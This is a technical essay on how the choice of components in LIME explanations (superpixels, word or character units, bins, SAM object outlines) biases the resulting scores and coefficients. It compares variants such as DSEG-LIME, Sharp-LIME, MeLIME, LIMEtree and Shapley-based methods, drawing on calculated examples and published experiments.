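Here f_i and g_i are the outputs of the black box and the surrogate for sample i, π_i is the proximity weight, and f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting f̄.

tensorwatch's *def explain_instance_with_data()*, a copy of LIME's fitting function, computes the score on the same samples and weights that it has just used for the fit. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that holds samples back for validation, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few of them. If the outputs were pure noise, ordinary least squares with d components and N samples would still reach an R² of about d/(N − 1). That is only 0.06 for 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, but it is 1 for 49 regions and 50 samples.

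The function also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which the user can compare with the black box's output. Many users of the image explainer probably see neither number, because the drawing function in the LIME documentation returns only a picture and a mask of the highlighted regions. The R version, lime, puts the score in a results column called "model_r2".

### Where the score falls

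Consider again the detector that fires only when all p components containing a shape are on. Under fair coin flips and equal weights, each of these components has a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). An on/off component has a variance of ¼, so the variance of the surrogate's output is

$$p \times \frac14 \times \left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{4^p}$$

The detector's own output is 1 with probability 1/2^p, which gives it a variance of (2^p − 1)/4^p. R² is the ratio of the two:

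$$R^2 = \frac{p}{2^p - 1}$$

| Components the detector needs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Surrogate's prediction for the original (the detector gives 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

These results are calculated, not measured on a real network. Once the shape spans three components, the surrogate misses more than half of the variation, so the low R² serves as a warning. If the user merges the three components into one, R² returns to 1.

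Users can't tell from a low R² what is wrong, though. A detector that needs any one of the p components has the same coefficients and variance as one that needs all p, so it gets the same R². The surrogate's prediction for the original input does differ. With three components, it is 0.5 if the detector needs all of them and 1.25 if any one is enough.

For tables, R² can be low even when the black box is as simple as f(x) = x. Suppose a column's values run evenly from 0 to 8, and LIME uses four equal bins and equal weights. R² is then about 0.06 for a row with the value 4.5 and 0.56 for a row in the top bin. With three equal bins, the row at 4.5 gets a coefficient of 0 and an R² of 0. The zero R² is useful here because it shows that the output varies in a way the surrogate has missed.

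### Why the highest score does not pick the best division

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the surrogate's faithfulness to choose between families of surrogates, such as weighted sums and decision trees. This is reasonable because every family has to match the same samples. But different ways of dividing an input into components produce different samples, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

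For the input "not bad film", a surrogate with one component per word has an R² of 0.24 under equal weights. Treating "not bad" as one component raises R² to 1, partly because LIME no longer queries "bad film" or "not film". If the whole input were a single component, there would be only two masks, everything on and everything off, and a straight line can always pass through two points. R² would then be 1 for any black box whose output differs between the two masks, but the explanation would be useless. Picking the division with the highest R² therefore partly favors coarser components.

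### Average brightness and sepia photographs

Now let the black box return the average brightness of an image with n pixels. This is a weighted sum of pixels in which every weight is 1/n, so by the formula for linear black boxes the coefficient of component j is

$$\beta_j = \frac1n \sum_{u \in j} (x_u - \bar x_u)$$

If LIME replaces each component with its own mean colour, the differences cancel and every coefficient is zero. If it replaces each component with black, x̄_u is zero and each coefficient is that component's share of the total brightness. Suppose sky with an average brightness of 0.8 fills 40% of a photograph, and ground with an average brightness of 0.3 fills the other 60%. The black box returns 0.5 for this photograph.

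| Replacement | Sky | Ground | Outputs over the four masks | Fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0 | 0.5 every time | 0 |
| Black | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.5 | 0 |

(These figures are again calculations, without the ridge penalty.)

With mean colour, the surrogate predicts every sample perfectly with a constant 0.5. R² is then 0 divided by 0. Scikit-learn, the Python library that does the fit, scores an exact match as 1 by convention, though rounding errors could turn the ratio into almost anything. The surrogate's prediction for the original photograph is also exactly right. The user would see no sign of a problem in the fit, even though darkening the whole photograph by a fifth would lower the model's output from 0.5 to 0.4.

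Painting hidden regions black varies the brightness across samples, and the surrogate fits them with correct, non-zero coefficients and an R² of 1. But no component represents brightness, so the explanation can only show where the brightness is. A user who sees the sky highlighted could easily conclude that the model recognises skies.

The original paper's example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" has the same difficulty. Ribeiro's team don't work out what LIME would return, but this is easy for simple versions of the model. If switched-off regions are filled with mean colour, a sepia region stays sepia, so the output barely changes and the coefficients are close to zero. The paper describes switched-off superpixels as greyed out, which removes the tone. With greying, if the model's output is the share of the picture that is sepia, each region gets a coefficient equal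 to its share of the area, and R² is 1.

Suppose instead that the model returns 1 when more than half of the picture is sepia, and that the picture has 61 equal regions. Each region gets a coefficient of about 0.10, and R² is 0.64. The detector that needed three components had a lower R², 0.43, although its explanation picked out exactly the right regions and this one gives every region equal weight. The surrogate's prediction for the original picture is a much better warning here, because it is 3.6 for an output that can't exceed 1. But it only shows that a weighted sum fits badly, and the user would still have to think of sepia as the possible cause.

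### Word scores for a character-based classifier

The tutorial eli5's *TextExplainer* shows that a score can favour the wrong components. It explains predictions for a message about kidney stones and measures the surrogate's fit on held-out samples to guard against overfitting. It uses accuracy, which is how often the surrogate picks the same class as the black box, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the surrogate's probabilities are from the black box's (0 is a perfect match). Both measures give more weight to samples close to the original message.

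| Black box | What LIME varies and fits | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on 100 numbers computed from the words | Words and word pairs | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Rule: odd length, or contains "medication" | Words and word pairs | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| The same rule | The same, plus whether the length is odd | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Classifier on sequences of 4 or 5 characters | Words and word pairs | 0.92 | 0.02 |
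| The same classifier | Characters, 5,000 samples | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| The same classifier | Characters, 50,000 samples | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| The same classifier | Characters, at most three replaced | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The tutorial uses an artificial rule about odd length to make LIME fail. Deleting words changes the length of the message, so the samples contained evidence of the rule, but the surrogate had no term for it. The scores fell, then recovered once the surrogate had such a term. This is the favourable case, although someone still had to suspect that odd and even lengths mattered.

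The character-based classifier is more worrying because it is an ordinary trained model with 88% test accuracy. eli5 can read its weights directly, so the true explanation is available for comparison. Word-based LIME gave a plausible but different explanation, with a divergence as low as in the first row. It deletes only whole words, never parts of them, so none of its samples could show that the explanation was wrong. Character-based LIME correctly found that only the first part of "medication" mattered, but scored far worse. Using ten times as many samples removed much of the difference in scores, but took longer than training the classifier had.

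In the last row, removing three characters almost never changed the predicted class, so the surrogate could hardly get the class wrong, even though its probabilities were poor. The library's page *LIME* warns in general that a high score may only mean that the samples are too easy and uniform. R² is less vulnerable to this problem than accuracy because it compares the errors with how much the outputs vary. It has no advantage in the comparison between words and characters, because the samples there never test the explanation's weak point.

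More than one explanation can also get a good score. For the support vector machine, a small decision tree that used only "kidney" and "pain" scored 0.98 and 0.04, almost as well as a surrogate with a weight for every word.

### Is it bias, or a different question?

Some would object to calling any of this bias, arguing that the components define the question and that different questions have different correct answers. Han and colleagues' theorem about neighbourhoods supports this view, and they conclude from it that looking for the best explanation is futile until somebody specifies the neighbourhood. SelfExplainML's documentation page *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* has a simple example. The hour of the day contributes a lot to one prediction when it is compared with zero and almost nothing when it is compared with the average, and both figures are correct for the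 same model. The second figure is small because the hour in that row, 11 am, is close to the average.

The opposing view is based on how readers use LIME's weights. The usual advice, also given in LIME's README (copied on ecosyste.ms), is to subtract the weights of removed words from the prediction, which treats the weights as facts about the classifier. Even Sokol and Flach, who hold that the components define the question, warn that moving a bin border can produce opposite explanations of the same prediction and so undermine trust in them. They think it may be counterproductive to rely on automatically generated components without telling the audience how those components behave.

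The husky experiment shows how easily people infer more from a region than its coefficient supports. After seeing the explanations, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow as a possible feature, up from 12 before. The paper describes the classifier as predicting "Wolf" when there is snow "or light background at the bottom". A highlighted patch of snow is consistent with either. The students' answer was good mainly because the experimenters had made sure that every training photograph of a wolf contained snow.

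The first view is right about the mathematics, but accepting it would excuse some misleading explanations. Some questions about a model have answers that don't depend on the components, such as whether it uses a certain column, or whether it would still label a photograph "retro" without the sepia tone. Components that suggest the wrong answer to such a question mislead the reader. But how much more a dog's face matters than its collar depends on where the face component ends and what replaces it, so two different rankings can both be correct. LIME's output looks the same in both cases. A heatmap doesn't specify how the image was divided or what replaced the removed parts, so a reader can't tell which question it answers.

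### Trying several component spaces

Sokol and Flach recommend measuring how stable an explanation is when the component settings change. There is good evidence that this can expose problems. Telnoff and colleagues used text boxes to find identification codes on scanned invoices, and SLIC superpixels often missed those codes. Explanations of the character-based classifier above also differed considerably depending on whether the components were words or characters.

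Agreement is harder to interpret, because several component spaces can miss the same effect. For the brightness model, quickshift, SLIC and a plain grid would all give every segment zero weight when hidden segments are filled with their mean colour. A user who compared only segmenters would take this as strong confirmation of the explanation, but filling the segments with black would give different results. It is therefore better to vary the replacement and the type of component as well as the segment borders.

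Some agreement between coarser and finer divisions is also automatic. If LIME hides each region independently with probability one half and fills hidden regions with one fixed colour, a merged region's coefficient always equals the sum of its parts' coefficients, so finding that sum is not evidence that the finer division was sound. Checking whether the other regions' coefficients change by more than the sampling noise is more informative.

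### Inputs that do not come from masks

A more independent check changes the input in a way that no mask can. For a supposedly "retro" photograph, one could neutralise the colours of the whole picture and query the model once.

The eli5 tutorial uses a weaker test. It deletes six of the highlighted words and word stems from the message about kidney stones, and the probability of the medical class falls from 0.995 to 0.376. This confirms that the words matter together, but LIME also made its samples by deleting words, so the test has the same limits as those samples.

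Han and colleagues give a numerical example of what LIME's masked samples can miss. The black box is sin(πx), the input is x = 1, and the replacement value is 0. The output is 0 whether the component is on or off, so its coefficient is 0 and the fit is perfect. But the output is 1 at x = 0.5, a value that no mask produces.

They also ran an experiment on real data. For 100 test rows, they took the columns that each explanation method rated least important and either set them to zero or added random noise. If a method has rated the columns correctly, the prediction should hardly change. LIME and the other methods based on zeroing or scaling the inputs did best when the columns were set to zero, while methods based on the model's gradients did best when noise was added. The pattern held for several models and on data about life expectancy and home loans.

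This is fairly strong evidence that success on masks doesn't carry over to other changes, at least for numerical tables. It is weaker evidence about how to group inputs into components, since each column was its own component. It also means that the kind of change used in a fresh-input check largely determines which explanation looks good, so the user has to pick one that will occur in practice, such as dim lighting for a camera or misspellings for a text filter.

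The surrogate accepts only masks, so it can't predict the output for an arbitrary photograph, and its R² can't be measured on fresh inputs. Han and colleagues therefore argue that when the black box takes continuous inputs, LIME is, strictly speaking, approximating the black box combined with the rule that rebuilds an input from a mask, rather than the black box alone.

### Models with known behaviour

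The remaining check is to run LIME on a model whose behaviour the user already knows, using the intended components and replacement. In the simulated tests from 2016, LIME recovered over 90% of the words that simple classifiers used, but each of those words was also a component.

Two further experiments in the same paper come closer to real use. In the first, the researchers declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and tested whether LIME's coefficients could predict if removing those features would change the classifier's answer. LIME did better than the three alternatives on every model, including a random forest that received averaged word embeddings instead of words. This is evidence that components can work when they differ from the model's inputs, though the test again consisted of removing words. In the second, the researchers planted ten artificial features that were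 linked to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They paired random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user who distrusted the planted features chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Neither experiment shows what happens when a fault has no component of its own, because every planted fault had one.

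Users can test a LIME set-up on a function with a known fault. Before using LIME to check whether a medical classifier relies on the exposure of its scans, for example, they can run the same set-up on a function that returns average brightness. If every coefficient is zero, the set-up would not reveal a reliance on exposure in the real classifier either. If the coefficients are large, the set-up can respond to brightness, but its explanation will be a map of bright regions, with nothing to distinguish it from a map of things the model recognises.

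## Do better components remove the bias?

LIME's coefficients always depend on the chosen components, so a better division changes this dependence but can't remove it. It can still help if readers can use the new components to answer a question they have.

In 2025, Knab and colleagues surveyed 48 variants of LIME and sorted them by the step each one changes: forming the components, drawing samples, fitting the surrogate or presenting the result. Only 18 change how the components are formed, and several of those cluster the training data instead of dividing the input differently. About 30 change the sampling. The survey also found that half of the variants lack public code and that many papers compare their method only with standard LIME, so it is often unclear how the variants compare with each other.

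### Whole objects as components

Knab, Marton and Bartelt, who wrote the survey with a fourth author, had already built one of these variants, DSEG-LIME. *Beyond Pixels* (2024), their paper on the method, points out that quickshift, SLIC and similar segmenters were never meant to tell objects apart. DSEG-LIME instead gets its components from SAM ("Segment Anything"), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts.

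1. Lay a grid of 32 × 32 points over the picture and let SAM outline whatever lies at each point. The outlines may overlap, as those of a car and its door do.
2. Discard every outline that contains fewer than 500 pixels.
3. Arrange the rest in a tree. If a large enough share of outline B lies inside outline A, B becomes a part of A.
4. Keep the outlines that are not part of any other, and give each leftover pixel to the nearest one.
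5. Run LIME as usual, with these regions as components.
6. If the user wants more detail, split the regions with the largest coefficients into their parts and run LIME again.

The user sets the level of detail by choosing how many levels of the tree to use. In one example, the convolutional network EfficientNetB4 gives the label "zebra" a probability of 0.17 for a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra. With one level, the explanation highlights the whole animal, which isn't very informative, but with two levels it highlights the striped parts.

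(The text and the pseudocode disagree about the sixth step. In the text, the other regions stay in the second run. In the pseudocode only the new parts remain, and filling the leftover pixels would then attach the background to pieces of the object.)

Knab and colleagues tested the method on 100 pictures, using 256 samples per explanation and replacing removed regions with the mean colour. They tuned four ordinary segmenters to return about as many regions as SAM, 21 on average. Each explanation consisted of at most three regions whose coefficients stood out from the rest. They also recruited 87 people online to rate explanations of 20 of the pictures on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the results for plain LIME on EfficientNetB4.

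| Regions | Class stays when only the explanation is visible | Class changes when the explanation is hidden | Incremental deletion (lower is better) | Relative size of explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 77 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 1.49 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
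| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

People clearly preferred the SAM regions. Among the tests on the network itself, only the second column shows a large gain. SAM's explanations were also bigger, but size can't fully explain that gain. When the researchers used two levels of the tree, the size barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16, yet hiding the explanation changed the class in only 45 pictures instead of 72, close to SLIC's 39. So most of the advantage probably comes from hiding an entire object at once. If a network can recognise a dog from any of several parts, it can still do so when three of them are hidden. Components that hold all the evidence in one piece therefore score better on this test. Such components are useful to a reader, but the test doesn't measure whether the coefficients are accurate.

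The incremental deletion results are puzzling. This test hides regions one at a time, most important first, and tracks the network's confidence until the class changes. SAM's score drops from 1.12 with plain LIME to between 0.44 and 0.50, the best of all, with three other variants that sample or fit differently. The ordinary segmenters score about the same with every variant. The same pattern appears on three further networks, so chance can't explain it. My best guess is that the cause is something in how plain LIME ran with the SAM regions, but until someone finds it, neither 1.12 nor 0.44 is a safe basis for a comparison.

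The gain also varies between networks. With ResNet-101, hiding the explanation changed the class in 56 of 100 pictures, compared with 40 for the best ordinary segmenter. The figures were 82 and 74 on a vision transformer, and 67 and 64 on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The method can also fail. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM treated the whole picture as one segment, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while SLIC still produced usable regions.

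### Cell nuclei as components

Specialist pictures may need components that only a specialist would choose. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) explained a network that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue. Their method, Sharp-LIME, uses the outline of each cell nucleus as a component. The outlines come from existing annotations or a second neural network, and a pathologist can also draw regions by hand. Sharp-LIME splits the background into nine equal squares, because one huge region might get a large coefficient just for its size.

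On images of breast tissue, tumour nuclei had an average coefficient of 0.022 and background squares −0.018. Tumour nuclei also scored significantly higher than every other type of nucleus. These differences are better evidence than an explanation that merely looks neat, since the outlines didn't identify which nuclei belonged to a tumour. But tumour nuclei are often larger than healthy ones, so painting them black also changes more pixels. Comparing nuclei of equal size would show how much of the difference remains.

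Graziani and colleagues also report better stability. Over three runs with different random seeds, their component rankings had a rank correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.015 for standard LIME. Even at 0.18, the order changes almost completely from one run to the next. The most important region was steadier, with an agreement score of 0.62 against 0.38 for standard LIME, where 1 is perfect. They drew only 200 samples per explanation, so much of the remaining variation could be sampling noise.

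Three of five experts in digital pathology found Sharp-LIME easier to understand than standard LIME and Grad-CAM, another heatmap method. But individual nuclei still can't represent some features the network may use. If it responds to how densely the nuclei are packed, for example, the explanation can only spread that effect over many of them.

### Changing the samples instead

Some variants keep the components and change which combinations LIME samples. The survey by Knab and colleagues describes one for images, MPS-LIME, which links neighbouring superpixels and samples from cliques, groups in which every region is linked to every other. LIME's usual coin flips leave three given regions visible together in only one sample out of eight, but MPS-LIME can show them together more often if they form a clique. However, at most four connected regions in a flat picture can all border one another,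 so an object that the segmenter has cut into ten pieces would not fit into one clique.

Sampling regions together also has a drawback. Suppose two neighbours are always on or off together, and only the first affects the black box's output, by 0.6. Their columns in the masks are identical, so the fit can determine only the sum of their coefficients. The ridge penalty splits that sum equally, 0.3 each, because this minimizes the sum of their squares. One merged component would give the same information, but the two coefficients look like separate findings. Linking regions less strictly weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In both cases, the coefficients still depend on the original borders and the replacement.

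Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, reverse the order of the steps. LIME draws a mask and builds an input from it. MeLIME first draws a realistic input near the original, queries the black box, and only then translates the input into features that people can read. The user supplies the translation, and can choose among four ways of drawing inputs:

- For tables with few columns, it picks a nearby row of the training data and adds a little noise.
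- For tables with many columns, it does the same after compressing the columns into a few combined ones.
- For images and other complex data, a neural network compresses the input, shifts the compressed version slightly and expands it again.
- For text, it replaces one randomly chosen word with a word of similar meaning.

MeLIME draws samples in batches until the coefficients and the fitting error stabilize, which reduces sampling noise. Component bias remains because the user's translation determines what the explanation can express, just as the rule h does in LIME.

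Botari and colleagues use a spiral as their main example. Each input is a point with coordinates x₁ = θ cos θ and x₂ = θ sin θ, plus a little noise, and a small neural network predicts the length of the spiral up to that point. At the point (0, 8), MeLIME gives most of the importance to x₁, with a negative sign, while LIME gives it to x₂. They count LIME's answer as wrong because its samples lie off the spiral, where the network had no training data.

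Both answers follow from the spiral's formula. Near (0, 8), following the curve outwards means moving almost straight left, and each unit to the left adds about one unit of length. Moving straight down from (0, 7.9) to the inner turn at (0, 1.6) reduces the length from about 32 to 2, or nearly 5 per unit of x₂. LIME's samples span different turns, while MeLIME's stay on one. MeLIME's answer is right for someone who cares about inputs that can occur. But both explanations use the same two columns as components, so the example is evidence only about sampling.

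Realistic samples can also hide a word's importance. In "not bad film", deleting "bad" lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.3. Replacing "bad" with a word of similar meaning might give "not awful film". A good classifier would score this about the same as the original, so "bad" would seem unimportant. The text sampler also changes only one word at a time, so it never changes "not" and "bad" together.

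Most remedies from 2026, such as LIME-LLM, MCal and inpainting with LaMa, also do not change the components. The text boxes for scanned documents are an exception. Knab and colleagues had suggested in their survey that large language models could help choose both features and samples. They distinguish this from letting a language model imitate the black box's decision, though LIME-LLM's way of choosing replacement words makes the distinction less clear.

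### Trees that keep combinations together

A decision tree surrogate can describe combinations of components that a weighted sum can't. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree fits such a tree to the masks. Each branching point tests whether one component is on, and each leaf gives the average output for the masks that reach it.

For "not bad film", the tree splits first on whether "not" is on, then on whether "bad" is on. It doesn't use "film". Its four leaves are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, which match the black box's values exactly. A reader can see at once that the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

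A tree with one leaf for every mask matches the black box perfectly, provided each mask always produces the same input. With d components, the tree has 2^d leaves, or 2,048 for a photograph with 11 regions and about 10¹⁸ for one with 60. A much smaller tree may be enough, depending on the black box.

| Black box | Leaves for an exact match | R² of a weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad film" | 4 | 0.24 |
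| Detector that needs all of three regions | 4 | 0.43 |
| Detector that needs any one of three regions | 4 | 0.43 |
| Sum of ten separate contributions | 1,024 | 1 |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The two detectors have identical LIME coefficients but different trees, so a reader can tell them apart by their trees. In the last row the tree is the worse choice, because it has to test all ten components to determine the sum. A user who doesn't know which kind of model she has could fit both surrogates to the same samples and compare their errors, which requires no extra queries.

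LIMEtree also explains several classes with one tree, where LIME fits a separate surrogate to each. Its loss is the weighted average over the samples of

$$\frac12 \sum_{c} \bigl(f_c(h(x,z)) - g_c(z)\bigr)^2$$

where c runs over the explained classes. The factor ½ keeps the loss between 0 and 1, since the largest possible sum is 2, when f and g are each certain of a different class. The algorithm adds branches until the loss falls below a limit that the user sets. Explaining classes together helps with near-identical ones. For the blackened photograph of an "Eskimo dog", a leaf with both probabilities would make the switch to "Siberian husky" obvious, whereas an explanation of "Eskimo dog" alone suggests that the evidence for the dog has gone.

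Sokol and Flach report advantages over LIME on images and tables and in a pilot user study. They guarantee that the tree matches the model perfectly, but only on the masks. If a model uses average brightness and filling regions with their mean colour doesn't change its output, the tree is a single leaf that fits perfectly but is no more informative than a row of zero coefficients. Splitting a shape across three regions still changes the explanation, but the tree's rule then requires all three, which is easier to interpret than three coefficients of 0.25.

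### Shapley weights

Replacing LIME's weights with those that produce Shapley values is another common proposal. To compute a Shapley value, start with every component off and switch them on one by one in a random order. Note how much the output changes when component j comes on, and average this over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

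S is a set of other components that are already on, and f(S) is the black box's output when only those are on. For each order of turning on the components, the changes in output add up to the difference between the output with all components on and the output with all of them off, so the Shapley values do too.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 when all p components that contain a shape are on, and 0 otherwise. The output changes when the last of these components is turned on, and each is last equally often, so each gets 1/p of the credit.

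| Components that hold part of the shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficient of each, fair coins and equal weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Shapley value of each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Total, LIME | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Total, Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values improve on LIME when a picture is finely divided. A shape split into ten pieces practically disappears from LIME's explanation, while its Shapley values remain large enough to notice. But each piece's share still depends on how the picture is divided. In the earlier example of a dog's face and its collar, if a border splits the face, the collar still ranks first, as it does with LIME.

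When a user merges two regions, LIME with fair coins gives the merged region the sum of their old values, but the total over all regions can change. Shapley values keep that total fixed, but the merged region's value can differ from the sum of the old ones. For example, if a detector needs three regions, each has a Shapley value of 0.33. If the user merges two of them, the merged region gets 0.5 instead of 0.67, and the third region's value rises to 0.5. So with Shapley values too, merging can change the value of a region that wasn't merged.

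Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with an earlier method, Explain Any Concept (EAC), which combines SAM's outlines with Shapley values. They tested both on 50 pictures and a ResNet. Hiding EAC's explanation changed the predicted class in 38 pictures, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, and showing only the explanation preserved the class in 35, compared with 20. EAC's explanations were also less than half as large. But EAC took 327 seconds per explanation, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it uses the network's internal representations, so it can't explain a true black box. The comparison shows that two methods can differ a great deal even when they start from the same segmentation model. It doesn't establish that Shapley weights are better, because EAC's access to the network's internals may account for much of its lead.

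### Do recognisable components show what the model uses?

The main objection to components such as SAM's is that they match human concepts, which makes the explanations easier to accept but does not show that the model uses those concepts. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the texture of their fur. If the whole dog is one component, LIME gives it a large coefficient, and a reader will probably conclude that the network recognises the animal's shape. Superpixels that cover patches of fur might make the reader question that conclusion.

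The user ratings can't resolve this objection, because participants didn't know what EfficientNetB4 had used. They saw the picture, the predicted class and the highlighted regions, and rated how well these fitted their own understanding. An explanation that outlined the named object would therefore have rated well even if it was wrong. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. The pathologists' opinions have the same limit. Two of the five said that Sharp-LIME increased their confidence in the network's decisions, which is only desirable if those decisions are reliable.

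Defenders can reply that they also tested the explanations on the networks, which doesn't depend on human taste. Hiding the SAM regions changed the prediction far more often than hiding SLIC's. When Knab and colleagues also scrambled EfficientNetB4's parameters, the new explanations led to different predictions in 74 of 100 pictures with SAM's regions and in 67 to 70 with the others, so object outlines don't seem to dictate the explanation regardless of the network. Graziani and colleagues found that coefficients for nuclei were close to zero when the network was untrained, but this is a weaker check because an untrained network's output may hardly react to anything.

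A further test separates the effect of large regions from that of recognisable ones. Knab and colleagues replaced SAM with DETR, another network that outlines objects, and found that its regions often did not match human concepts. On 50 pictures, hiding the explanation changed the class in 34 with DETR and in 34 with SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, compared with 21 for SLIC. A high score evidently does not require recognisable regions. But SAM 2's explanations achieved the same result with about half the area of DETR's (relative sizes of 0.16 and 0.34), which is probably the best argument for SAM 2's outlines.

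None of these tests shows which property of a region the network responds to, because hiding a dog, for example, removes its shape, fur and colour together. Defenders can better argue that recognisable components at least make the question clear. Asking whether the prediction changes when a guitar disappears makes sense to a reader in a way that asking about half a guitar and some carpet does not. The answer is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the network has a concept of guitars.

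Recognisable components can also expose a model's faults. The text boxes that revealed the identification codes on scanned invoices were units any office worker would recognise. DSEG-LIME might not do as well with small clues, because it discards outlines of fewer than 500 pixels. A watermark of 20 × 20 pixels has 400, so it would become part of a neighbouring object. If the network relied on the watermark, LIME would attribute the prediction to the object, and the explanation would look sensible. Lowering the limit keeps such marks separate but produces more components and more sampling noise.
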